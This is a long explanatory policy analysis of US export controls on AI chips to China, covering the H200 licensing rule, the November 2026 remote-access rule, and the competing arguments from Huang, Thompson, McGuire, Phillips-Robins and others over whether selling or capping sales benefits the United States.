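# Selling AI chips to China: how Huawei's progress, capital, energy and TSMC capacity decide whether it is beneficial

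## The chips, the export rules and where sales stand

AI models run on specialised chips, and American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best ones. Since October 2022 the United States government has restricted sales of the most powerful chips to China. It tightened the limits in 2023, then in January 2026 loosened them for one fairly powerful chip, the Nvidia H200. Officials, chip companies and researchers have disagreed throughout about whether selling to China is good for the United States.

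Much of the disagreement is over facts that nobody knows well. American chips might replace Chinese ones in Chinese data centres or add to them. Sales to China might reduce the supply for American buyers, or the extra orders might lead TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the chips, to build more factories. People also mean different things by "beneficial". Some judge a sale by its effect on the American lead in computing power and others by its effect on the market position of American companies, so the same sale can look good to one group and bad to the other.

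### What an AI chip consists of

An AI chip is a package holding several pieces of silicon. The logic die does the calculations, mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it supply data quickly. Memory speed often limits how fast a trained model can generate text, because the logic die has to wait for data. The last step, advanced packaging, joins the logic die and HBM into one working chip; TSMC's version is called CoWoS. A shortage of logic dies, HBM or packaging is enough to hold up finished chips.

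Nvidia designs its chips but owns no chip factories. TSMC makes the logic dies and does most of the packaging, while SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the HBM. Nvidia's smaller American rival AMD relies on largely the same suppliers. TSMC improves its manufacturing in generations called process nodes, such as 7 nm and 3 nm, and each newer node fits more transistors into the same area.

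China has been building its own supply chain for AI chips. Huawei designs the Ascend line, SMIC fabricates logic dies for Huawei, and CXMT makes memory. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that the US Congress has named SMIC and CXMT as security risks. American rules bar Huawei from using TSMC and SMIC from buying the best manufacturing equipment.

### How the rules measure a chip

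American export rules rate a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (multiply two numbers, add the result to a third), in trillions per second. Bit length is the size of the numbers in bits. The formula doubles MacTOPS because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately, so in practice TPP is the datasheet speed times the bit length. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800 (989 × 16). It performs about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP.

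Researchers who compare countries or companies usually count in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same rated speed. A chip with a TPP of 31,600 is two H100-equivalents.

Both measures count only rated arithmetic speed. The H200 has the same rated speed as the H100, so it counts as one H100-equivalent, even though its memory is larger and about 40% faster, which is an advantage in running trained models. The measures also leave out software and the links between chips, so comparisons of Huawei's output with Nvidia's in these units don't reflect differences in either.

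### From the first controls to the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office in charge of export controls, issued the first rules on 7 October 2022. They required licences for advanced AI chips, computers containing them and much of the equipment China would need to make its own. Nvidia responded with altered chips that fell just outside the limits. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) changed the limits to cover those chips too. In December 2024, BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Squire Patton Boggs, a law firm, described these controls in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024) as part of an effort to delay China's advanced AI and its domestic chip industry.

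Nvidia built the H20 for the Chinese sales that export rules still allowed. The chip has fast memory but a much slower logic die, and the H200 has roughly six times its performance, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. The Trump administration blocked H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. In August, Chinese regulators discouraged state-backed buyers from buying the chip, and many then cancelled their contracts.

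On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell the H200 and its AMD counterpart, the MI325X, to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, as JD Supra (2026) recounts. BIS put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then BIS had started from a presumption that it would refuse such licences. It now reviews them case by case, if the exporter meets these conditions:

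- The chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 clears the first limit easily and the MI325X only just, at about 20,900.
- Exports of the chip to China and Macau come to no more than 50% of what the company has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The rule's preamble counts products and its binding text counts aggregate TPP, but for a single model the two give the same answer.
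- The exporter certifies that the sale will not delay any American customer's order for any of its advanced chips, and that it will not divert foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. Whether anyone can test this is a hard question about how TSMC allocates its production.
- The buyer is not a military or intelligence user, screens its own customers, and discloses which Chinese and other listed companies will use the chips remotely.
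- An independent American laboratory tests a sample from every shipment, on American soil, before export.

The volume cap is based on American shipments of the chip, from the first shipment to the date of the application. Nvidia therefore started with a large allowance from past H200 sales, but the allowance grows only while Americans keep buying an ageing model.

Trump imposed the 25% charge separately, as a tariff under Section 232, a trade law on imports that affect national security. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, Nvidia brings them into the United States for testing, customs collects the tariff, and Nvidia re-exports them. Chips above the performance limits, including Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin generations, stayed under the presumption of denial. So did sales to the foreign sites of Chinese companies.

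### What reached China

The US administration cleared nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to a House committee's findings reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). The committee also said that the Commerce Department showed Nvidia its proposed conditions early in 2026, and that Nvidia sent back edits from Alibaba and ByteDance. It is unclear whether the department adopted any of the edits.

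Far fewer chips seem to have entered mainland China, because Beijing, wary of depending on American technology, set its own limits. Officials told leading technology companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, but should prefer Chinese chips to run them. Several large internet companies have obtained about 10,000 H200s each. About 600,000 more are in Hong Kong, according to two unnamed people quoted by Reuters in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* noted that Hong Kong does not have enough electricity to run that many. Buyers on the mainland clearly want the chips. By the end of October, sellers there were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, around three times the price a year earlier.

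Nvidia reported selling $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, about 2% of its revenue for the quarter. Hopper is the generation that includes the H200, but Financial Express (2026) cautions that Nvidia did not report the H200's share separately. The total seems too little to account for the stockpile of 600,000 chips, because it would come to $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. Either Nvidia booked most of those chips in other quarters, or it has not yet booked them as sales, or the figure of 600,000 is too high.

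### The November halt and the rule on remote access

On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and the most vocal advocate of selling to China, resigned on 12 November after the disclosure of his affair with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia customer. La República's *Nvidia endurece los controles sobre sus chips en el extranjero* (2026) reports that American authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed passed Nvidia chips to China, and that they suspected the executive of spying for Beijing. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and China denies the spying. By then, Beijing's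 import limits had left Nvidia with a licence to sell chips that its Chinese customers mostly could not import.

The day before Kress spoke, BIS had acted against another route to the same computing power, in which Chinese companies rent American chips in data centres outside China. The old rules did not clearly cover this. The law firm WilmerHale notes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that BIS had even advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations.

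Under the new rule, in force since 19 November, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP, which is the total across all the chips involved. The rule also covers companies from Macau and the other countries in BIS's Country Group D:5, such as Russia and Iran. The threshold equals about 760 H100s, at about 15,800 TPP each. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives about 750. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, which implies around 36,000 TPP each. The threshold is low compared with the largest AI data centres, which hold hundreds of thousands of chips.

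Linked data centres are counted together, so a customer cannot avoid the licence requirement by splitting work between sites. An operator also needs a licence if it starts renting chips to Chinese companies above the threshold after the chips are installed. Operators already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. If a data centre's operator cannot or will not identify its customers, the supplier must resolve that red flag before shipping. The rule exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or videos for users. The National Law Review (2026) sets out these terms, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the licence requirement covers remote computing used to train or supply models for the restricted companies.

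In the same document, BIS introduced a licence requirement for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the user is an American company that meets reporting requirements. It also gave foundries fewer ways to show that a chip they make for a Chinese designer is not meant for a data centre. Finally, it formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration that nobody had enforced.

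The rule's wording is clearer than its legal basis. According to WilmerHale, BIS had pushed for a statute, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority to control rented computing. The House passed the bill in January, but it has not become law.

### Why the question is still open

Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry responded to the rule on 17 November by promising unspecified countermeasures if the United States persisted. The ministry has not followed through so far, and on 24 November it extended its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals that chipmakers and weapons manufacturers need. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* interprets this as Beijing preserving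 the trade truce while it waits to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule.

Nvidia chose to halt sales and can reverse that decision, but it has not said whether the halt is temporary. The January rule still stands, so BIS can keep licensing the H200, and AMD can apply on the same terms. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November with Trump's backing, and in remarks to lawmakers on 1 December he again argued against a blanket ban but accepted that national security must set some boundaries, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

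In Congress, however, the Senate Banking Committee's Republican chairman and its senior Democrat both attacked the flow of advanced chips to China at a hearing on 3 December (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee wants to hear from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 17 December and has authorised a subpoena in case he declines (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). One Senate bill would let Congress review licences for advanced chips bound for China (Global News, *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*). White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said on 29 November that controls would tighten if officials confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China (Global Times, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*).

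For H200 sales to resume at scale, Washington has to keep granting licences, Nvidia has to be willing to ship, and Beijing has to let the chips in. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida.

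## The case for selling

People support selling AI chips to China for different reasons. Some want to keep Chinese developers on American technology, or to stop Huawei from having its home market to itself. Others think that withholding chips achieves little, that American companies should get the revenue, or that China is less likely to attack Taiwan if it needs the chips made there. These arguments depend on different facts, so one can be wrong while another is right.

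### Keeping developers on Nvidia

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang made his fullest case for selling in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. By his count, half of the world's AI developers are in China, and China contributes more open models (models that anyone can download and run) than any other country. Programmers use Nvidia's chips through CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, which has gathered libraries and tools for about 20 years. Huang argues that if Chinese developers work on Nvidia hardware, their models will run best on it, and companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and Africa that adopt the models will want Nvidia chips too. If the developers work on Huawei's chips, the same process will help Huawei. Much of the benefit Huang has in mind is therefore outside China. A month earlier, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing*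 (2026), he called this probably the biggest strategic issue for the American technology industry.

*Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, explains why developers might stay with the software they already use. Nvidia's CUDA works directly with the most popular tools for building AI models, such as PyTorch, while Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is built around Huawei's own tool, MindSpore. Moving from one to the other can cause expensive delays, and developers who have switched once may not want to switch back.

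The argument is urgent because lock-in helps whichever company has the developers now. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, as Ma reported in *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China* (2025). A year later he called the American restrictions a mistake that is "hard to unwind", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's China dilemma*.

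Patel doubted that the lock-in is strong. Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips. Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China for years, and Chinese carmakers and phone makers came to dominate anyway. Huang replied that moving a model to other chips takes a lot of work, and that computing platforms are much harder to replace than cars. Each could be right about different buyers. A leading AI company can pay engineers to support three kinds of chip, while a bank in the Gulf probably wants chips that work without extra engineering.

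Patel also asked how Huawei could win customers abroad while its chips stay at 7 nm and Nvidia's move towards 1.6 nm. Huang answered that the process node matters less than people think. He estimated that Blackwell's transistors were only about 75% better than Hopper's, but that Blackwell performed 50 times better, mostly because of design and software. This gives some reason to think Huawei could compete at 7 nm, but also to expect foreign buyers to keep choosing Nvidia for its design and software.

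Huang is right only if switching stays hard enough for years to influence what ordinary buyers choose. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz expects switching to get easier because AI can increasingly adapt the software.

### Giving Huawei a market to itself

Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that the harder it is for China to get American chips, the more it will invest in its own. Huawei has plenty of money and engineers for the effort. ITIF adds that many Chinese companies would rather buy American chips, so a ban shifts their orders to Chinese chipmakers. Those orders bring in revenue and customers who find the faults in a new chip and its software.

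Brookings is also concerned about Huawei's large sales of phones, connected cars and factory equipment in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa. Future AI services will probably divide their work between the device and the data centre, so countries with many Huawei devices would have a reason to buy Huawei's data-centre chips too, unless American chips were clearly better. Brookings would therefore sell China highly capable chips, though not the best, to weaken Huawei's incentive to catch up.

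The argument assumes that Huawei is short of customers. A chipmaker that already sells everything it can make loses little when a stronger rival enters its market. Mowshowitz thinks Huawei and Nvidia both sell all they can make, so selling to China mostly sends it Nvidia chips that would otherwise go to buyers elsewhere.

Beijing can also close the market itself. According to ITIF, the Chinese government decided in September 2025 to ban its companies from buying Nvidia's products, a month after Washington let Nvidia sell the H20 again. ITIF concludes that the American ban had been giving China exactly what it wanted. That may be true, but the Chinese ban also means that American permission is not enough to take customers from Huawei. Mowshowitz expects Beijing to stop any sales large enough to hurt Huawei. ITIF proposes pressing for market access in trade talks while Chinese companies still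 want the chips.

### Using more chips and more power

Huang also argues that export controls can't keep China short of computing power, because AI work divides well among many chips. A country with weaker chips can connect more of them, and China has the electricity to run them. He told Patel that China has empty data centres that are fully powered. He also said that a 7 nm chip is roughly as good as Hopper, on which companies had trained most of the models then in use. Patel estimated that Huawei's Ascend 910C has between a third and a half of the H200's performance, and Huang replied that the Chinese use twice as many chips. On Patel's figures, China would need 200,000 to 300,000 Ascends to match 100,000 H200s.

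ITIF thinks that comparing single chips misses Huawei's strategy of selling very large linked systems. Huawei's CloudMatrix joins 384 Ascend 910C chips and competes with an Nvidia system of 72 chips. The Atlas 950, which Huawei planned to release in 2026, joins 8,192 chips. It has 6.7 times the processing power of the Nvidia system due that year, the NVL144, but uses more than 50 times as many chips.

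The number of chips China can produce is therefore crucial, and abundant electricity does not show that it has enough. If powered data centres are empty, China is short of chips, and each one it imports adds to its computing power. When Patel asked how many chips Huawei had shipped, Huang said "millions" and pointed to the company's record year. Patel cited estimates that China has a tenth of America's computing power. ITIF gives a much higher figure, with China at about a quarter of the world's capacity and the United States at 44%. The figures may differ partly because of counting data centres in general and not just AI chips.

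Huang and Patel also disagree about how much a modest increase in China's computing power matters. They discussed Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had just found thousands of serious software flaws. Huang said Anthropic had trained it on a fairly ordinary amount of computing power, which China already has, so the controls come too late to prevent a Chinese equivalent. Patel replied that there is no single threshold, because more chips let a country train such a model sooner and run more copies of it as automated hackers, which increases the danger.

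### Paying for American research

ITIF argues that selling chips to China shifts revenue from Chinese chipmakers to American ones, which can spend it on their next chips. It opposes the 25% charge on H200 sales for the same reason.

Sales to Chinese customers are a small share of Nvidia's revenue. Customers headquartered in China accounted for $7.9 billion, or about 8%, of its revenue in the three months to 26 July 2026, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). That figure can include chips for data centres outside China. The licensed Hopper chips made up only about 2% of revenue in the following quarter. A 25% customs charge on their sale price would equal about half a percent of Nvidia's revenue.

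Money from chip sales to China helps American research only if the companies would otherwise spend less on it. That seems doubtful for a company as profitable as Nvidia, whose growth depends more on its suppliers' factories than on money. It is more plausible for AMD.

Huang sees a broader loss for the United States in giving up the Chinese market. He told Patel that China makes up about 40% of the world's technology industry, and that similar policies had already driven American telecoms equipment makers out of most of the world. Mowshowitz rejects the comparison with telecoms, and says that selling to China helps less than usual when American buyers want the same chips.

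### Giving China a reason to protect Taiwan

Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, made a different case in February 2025 in Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*. China claims Taiwan as its own, but a war there would probably wreck TSMC's factories, so China has a strong reason not to attack as long as it needs them too. American restrictions have weakened that reason by forcing companies such as Huawei to manage without TSMC, while the AI boom has made the United States more dependent on TSMC.

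Thompson would let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips and let Huawei make its own chips at TSMC. He expects Huawei would still place some orders with SMIC, but fewer and with less urgency. He would also close the loopholes in the ban on selling chipmaking equipment to China, so that Chinese factories fall further behind and China needs TSMC more. The United States would subsidise chip factories at home to reduce its own dependence on Taiwan.

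Thompson also thinks that a successful blockade of AI chips could be dangerous. China has been able to wait on Taiwan because its military and industrial position improves each year. If the United States seemed close to building military AI that China could not match, waiting would start to look like the worse choice. He repeated this point in January 2026 in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, noting that Chinese missiles could destroy TSMC's factories even without an invasion.

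Thompson accepts that his plan would free China to advance in AI, and that a stricter equipment ban might push it to develop its own tools. He calls some of the ideas distasteful and even dangerous, but sees no good options.

Thompson's case requires that chips weigh heavily in any Chinese decision about Taiwan, and that Beijing accepts depending on TSMC. He is betting that Huawei would choose better chips if it could get them, but Beijing has been limiting imports even of the H200, which makes that unlikely. His case is stronger if China doesn't already have plenty of chips, because a country whose own factories are good enough gains little from access to TSMC. He thinks American control of CUDA is worth having, but his case does not depend on Chinese developers staying with it.

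Thompson welcomed the H200 decision, but it covers only a small part of his plan. The chip is two generations old, and Huawei still cannot use TSMC.

### The administration's reasons

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its policy in January 2026, Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler said that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026)). In the rule, BIS called the change necessary for the national security benefits of American leadership in AI, but did not explain how the sales would produce them. It was clearer about the conditions on the sales, which are meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's and to protect the supply of chips to American users, and so accepted that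 careless selling could do harm.

Shortly before the H200 decision, David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, said that Huawei wanted American chips banned in China so that it could dominate there and then expand abroad. In the remarks, quoted by The Daily Wire, he said he wanted to take some of Huawei's market share with a "less current chip". He had defended H20 sales in similar terms in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025). A newer chip would attract more of Huawei's customers, but it would also give China more computing power.

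Sacks also gave a reason unrelated to Huawei. The United States needs some things from China, he said, and has to offer something in return. Chips would then be a bargaining concession, and the value of that concession would depend on what Beijing gave in exchange.

Within days of Trump's announcement, Sacks was less sure that the plan would work. He said China was "rejecting our chips" because it wanted to make its own (Advisor Perspectives, 2025).

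### Whether the arguments conflict

Mowshowitz, who owns Nvidia shares but opposes the sales, accuses Huang of contradicting himself. Huang says that Nvidia's chips are much better than China's, but also that China has all the chips it needs. He says that American sales would not change how much computing power China has, but also that they would determine whether its developers stay on CUDA. Mowshowitz also asks why China's powered data centres are empty if it has plenty of chips.

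Patel raised a version of this with Huang, who replied that people take the only option they have when there is no better one. Patel said a better chip means more computing power. Huang answered that Nvidia's chips are better because they are easier to program.

This reply is reasonable in principle. Suppose a Chinese company wants the computing power of 100,000 H200s and could get it from 250,000 Ascends. If it chose Nvidia to save its programmers trouble, the sale would change whose technology it used without giving China more computing power. But that is true only if Huawei would make 250,000 fewer Ascends without the order. If Huawei is already making as many as it can, another Chinese company will buy those Ascends, and China will have the H200s as well.

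So Huang's claims are consistent if Huawei can expand production about as fast as Chinese demand grows. The empty data centres suggest that it can't. Later in the exchange, Huang conceded that the sales would give China computing power and argued that the benefits to American technology were worth it. That position is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on China already having enough chips, but defending it still means weighing the benefits against the harm. When Patel asked him to acknowledge the harm, Huang returned to what would be lost by giving up the market.

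Supporters of selling also make conflicting arguments. ITIF says China doesn't need the H200 to compete, while Thompson wants China to need TSMC. Evidence that Huawei can produce good chips in large numbers would strengthen ITIF's case and weaken Thompson's.

### What would defeat each argument

Beijing already limits chip imports, which weakens the arguments that selling would take customers from Huawei and make China depend on TSMC. Other relevant facts are harder to establish.

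| Argument for selling | Facts that would defeat it |
| --- | --- |
| Developers stay on Nvidia | Chinese companies can move models between Nvidia and Huawei chips with little work, or foreign buyers don't care which chips a model was developed on |
| A closed market helps Huawei | Huawei sells everything it can make with or without competition from Nvidia, or Beijing blocks any sales that would hurt it |
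| China can use more, weaker chips | Chinese factories can't make enough logic dies or HBM to fill the data centres that China can power |
| Sales pay for American research | Nvidia and AMD would spend just as much on research and capacity without Chinese revenue |
| Dependence on TSMC protects Taiwan | Chinese leaders would give chips little weight in a decision about Taiwan, or would refuse to depend on TSMC, or SMIC catches up despite the equipment controls |
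| Chips are a useful bargaining concession | Beijing gives nothing in return that it would otherwise have withheld |

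## The case for withholding chips or capping their number

Some critics of the H200 decision would sell China no advanced AI chips. Others would allow some sales but cap the total, so that the United States keeps most of its lead. Both groups think computing power is the main American advantage in AI, but they disagree about how much of it the country can safely sell.

### Why withhold chips altogether

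In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, argues that China matches or beats the United States in data, researchers, algorithms, applications and electricity, but is weak in making AI chips. The computing power used to train a leading model has multiplied by about 4.2 each year since 2018, so a country short of chips has trouble keeping up however good its researchers are. DeepSeek, one of China's best AI laboratories, has repeatedly said that access to computing power is its biggest constraint.

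McGuire expects Huawei to produce only 1% to 2% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2027. With so little production at home, even ageing American chips would make a large difference. He estimated that selling China 3 million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than its own factories could make in a year until 2028 or 2029. Those chips would account for about 9% of the computing power Nvidia produced in 2026. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance shared them equally, each could build a data centre almost three times as powerful as the largest then operating. By May 2026, officials had approved fewer than 1 million chips.

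McGuire also thinks the sales would hurt American cloud companies. In late 2025 he knew of no large AI data centre outside China that a Chinese company owned and ran, which he attributed mainly to the chip shortage. With more H200s at home, Chinese companies could spare Huawei chips for data centres in developing countries. Nvidia could therefore gain customers while Amazon, Microsoft and Google lost them, which complicates Jensen Huang's argument that sales spread American technology.

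### Why civilian sales could help the military

In *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an interview for ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter on Chinese technology, McGuire describes three military uses of AI. It could automate logistics and planning, which would erode an advantage American forces have built through long practice. It could find and exploit weaknesses in an enemy's computers. It could also coordinate thousands of drones, which would require a great many chips to run the models.

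One argument for withholding chips treats all the AI chips in China as one pool. If Chinese companies fill their data centres with Nvidia chips, more of Huawei's chips are available to the armed forces, so American sales can help the Chinese military even if it never uses an American chip. Checking that a buyer is a civilian company does little to prevent this.

It is also hard to separate civilian buyers from military ones. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites research on organisations that had won several AI contracts from the Chinese military. Nearly three-quarters were civilian firms that reported no state ownership. The Chinese military also uses DeepSeek's model, and in January 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wrote that Nvidia had given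 DeepSeek extensive technical help in getting more out of its chips, according to MeriTalk.

The pool argument is right about the direction of the effect, but the size is less clear. Even in a shortage, Beijing would probably meet the armed forces' needs first, so extra H200s would first benefit civilian companies. McGuire replies that China faces harder choices in a shortage as military demand grows. The military case for withholding chips is therefore strongest if AI weapons turn out to need a large share of the country's chips.

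McGuire would consider letting Chinese companies rent American chips in American-run data centres, because the United States could cut off their access in a conflict. Just Security published a similar proposal to rent out computing power or sell AI models instead of chips. The November rule on remote access makes this compromise harder. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. His comment suggests that rented chips were meeting a real need.

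### Why the number of chips matters more than their generation

Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser then at the Carnegie Endowment, agreed that the H200 decision was "strategically baffling" but thought the damage depended on what came next. In *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (2025), he argued that the number of chips China can amass matters far more than which type it buys. AI companies link tens or hundreds of thousands of chips to train a model, and need more to run experiments and serve customers. A company with enough older chips can do most of what it could do with newer ones, at a higher cost.

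*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that a training cluster built from H200s would cost about 50% more than an equally fast one built from Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Running trained models on H200s would cost between about the same and five times as much, depending on the task. Nvidia advertises a thirtyfold advantage for Blackwell in running models, but IFP points out that this figure compares Blackwell's best case with Hopper's worst and doesn't adjust for price.

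In December 2025, 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still ran mainly on Hopper chips. The extra cost of using older chips has probably grown since then, as Nvidia has moved on to Rubin, but the disadvantage is still financial, and the Chinese government could help to pay for it.

Phillips-Robins therefore distinguishes between selling a few hundred thousand H200s and selling several million. At the lower number, the United States would keep a large lead, and many of the chips would replace ones that Chinese companies would otherwise have smuggled or rented. Sales in the millions could radically change the competition. IFP estimates that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the computing power produced in 2026 as China. Unlimited H200 sales would cut that ratio to between 1.2 and 6.7. These figures cover only one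 year's production, so the US lead in installed chips would shrink more slowly.

The Commerce Department can control the number of chips sold through export licences. It can set how many chips each licence covers and when it expires, and can revoke it. Phillips-Robins suggested releasing chips in small batches, each in return for progress on an issue such as rare-earth supplies. The administration had already been slow to deliver chips to the Gulf. Trump promised Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates large chip deals in May 2025, but the first approvals came six months later and covered only 35,000 of Nvidia's latest chips.

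### How a ratio cap works

The more developed proposals would cap China's total computing power at a share of America's. Moolenaar suggested 10% in an August letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), counting both the chips China makes and those it imports. He wanted to avoid "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips", in which each sale follows the rules but the total grows without limit.

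Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, propose a looser version for an administration that has already decided to sell. They put the American lead at roughly 10 to 1, and probably between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1, and would let it slip to 8 or 9 to 1. The number of chips the United States could still sell would be:

E = U / R − C

A cap on chip sales could keep the American stock of AI chips at or above a set multiple of China's stock from every source. Suppose the United States has 20 million H100-equivalents and China has 2 million. A 10-to-1 rule then allows no sales, a 9-to-1 rule allows about 220,000 H200s, and an 8-to-1 rule allows 500,000.

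The allowance grows quickly if the American stock does. CNAS says the American stock has historically grown about threefold a year, and estimates that China would make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026. On those figures, a year later the United States would have 60 million H100-equivalents and China 2.39 million. Even Moolenaar's stricter rule would then allow 3.6 million H200s, about four times what CNAS thinks the January 2026 rule allows. Phillips-Robins's warning against selling millions therefore applies to the stocks of 2026. After a few years of fast growth, selling the same number would fit within the ratio he and Tan recommend.

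Their rule protects a lead but sets no fixed limit on China's computing power, which could grow as fast as America's. That would be acceptable to someone who mainly wants American companies to stay ahead, but less so to someone who fears China will have enough computing power to run large numbers of automated hackers.

Both proposals also limit the quality of each chip. Moolenaar would allow chips only marginally better than the best that China makes in commercial quantities, while Phillips-Robins and Tan would allow chips that match them. The H200 has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's Ascend 910C and 50% more memory bandwidth, so it seems to exceed Phillips-Robins and Tan's limit. Nvidia would have to sell a slower chip until Huawei improved.

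### How this differs from the existing limits

From 2022 the Biden administration limited the performance of chips sold to China, and lowered the limit over time, to keep what its national security adviser called "as large of a lead as possible". The Trump administration has thought more about how many generations behind the chips should be, and officials have talked of selling chips about 18 months behind the best, or Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip. Under that approach China gets better chips whenever Nvidia improves, even if Huawei has made no progress.

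The January rule limits numbers only as a proportion of American purchases of the same model. CNAS estimates that this allows about 850,000 H200s, or nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents including AMD's MI325X. McGuire, in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, estimates about 1 million H200s, which would raise the computing power installed in China in 2026 by 250% compared with using only Chinese chips. Either estimate would rise to around 2 million if H100s and other newly eligible chips also counted.

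The cap is close to a fixed number because American buyers have mostly moved on from the H200. CNAS accepts that the American lead would widen if sales stayed fixed while the American stock kept tripling. The larger danger is that officials apply the same 50% formula to newer chips. McGuire calculates that applying it to the GB300, a Blackwell chip, could allow 2.5 million sales and increase the computing power China adds in 2027 more than tenfold. If the formula covered every generation, China could buy half as much computing power as the United States, on top of what it produces itself.

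| Type of limit | When Nvidia's chips improve | When China makes more chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance ceiling | Chinese buyers get nothing better | No change |
| Fixed number of generations behind | Chinese buyers get better chips | No change |
| January 2026 cap | No change unless officials admit newer models | No change |
| Ratio cap with a quality limit | More sales, as the American stock grows | Fewer sales, but of better chips if Huawei's improve |

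### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

The main objection to withholding, which Brookings raises, is that it pushes China to invest in its own chips. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence* likewise finds that American restrictions have accelerated Chinese investment and workarounds.

Phillips-Robins replies that China's drive for self-sufficiency began long before the chip controls, so selling H200s would not end it. McGuire adds that Beijing can protect Huawei whatever Washington does, by ensuring that all Chinese chips are sold and letting American chips meet the remaining demand. IFP expected SMIC to make about 2.75 times as many logic dies for Huawei at the end of 2026 as at the start, and thought American sales would not slow SMIC down.

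These replies are persuasive as long as Huawei can sell all the chips it makes. They don't rebut Huang's point about software, because programmers limited to Huawei chips would improve Huawei's tools even during a chip shortage.

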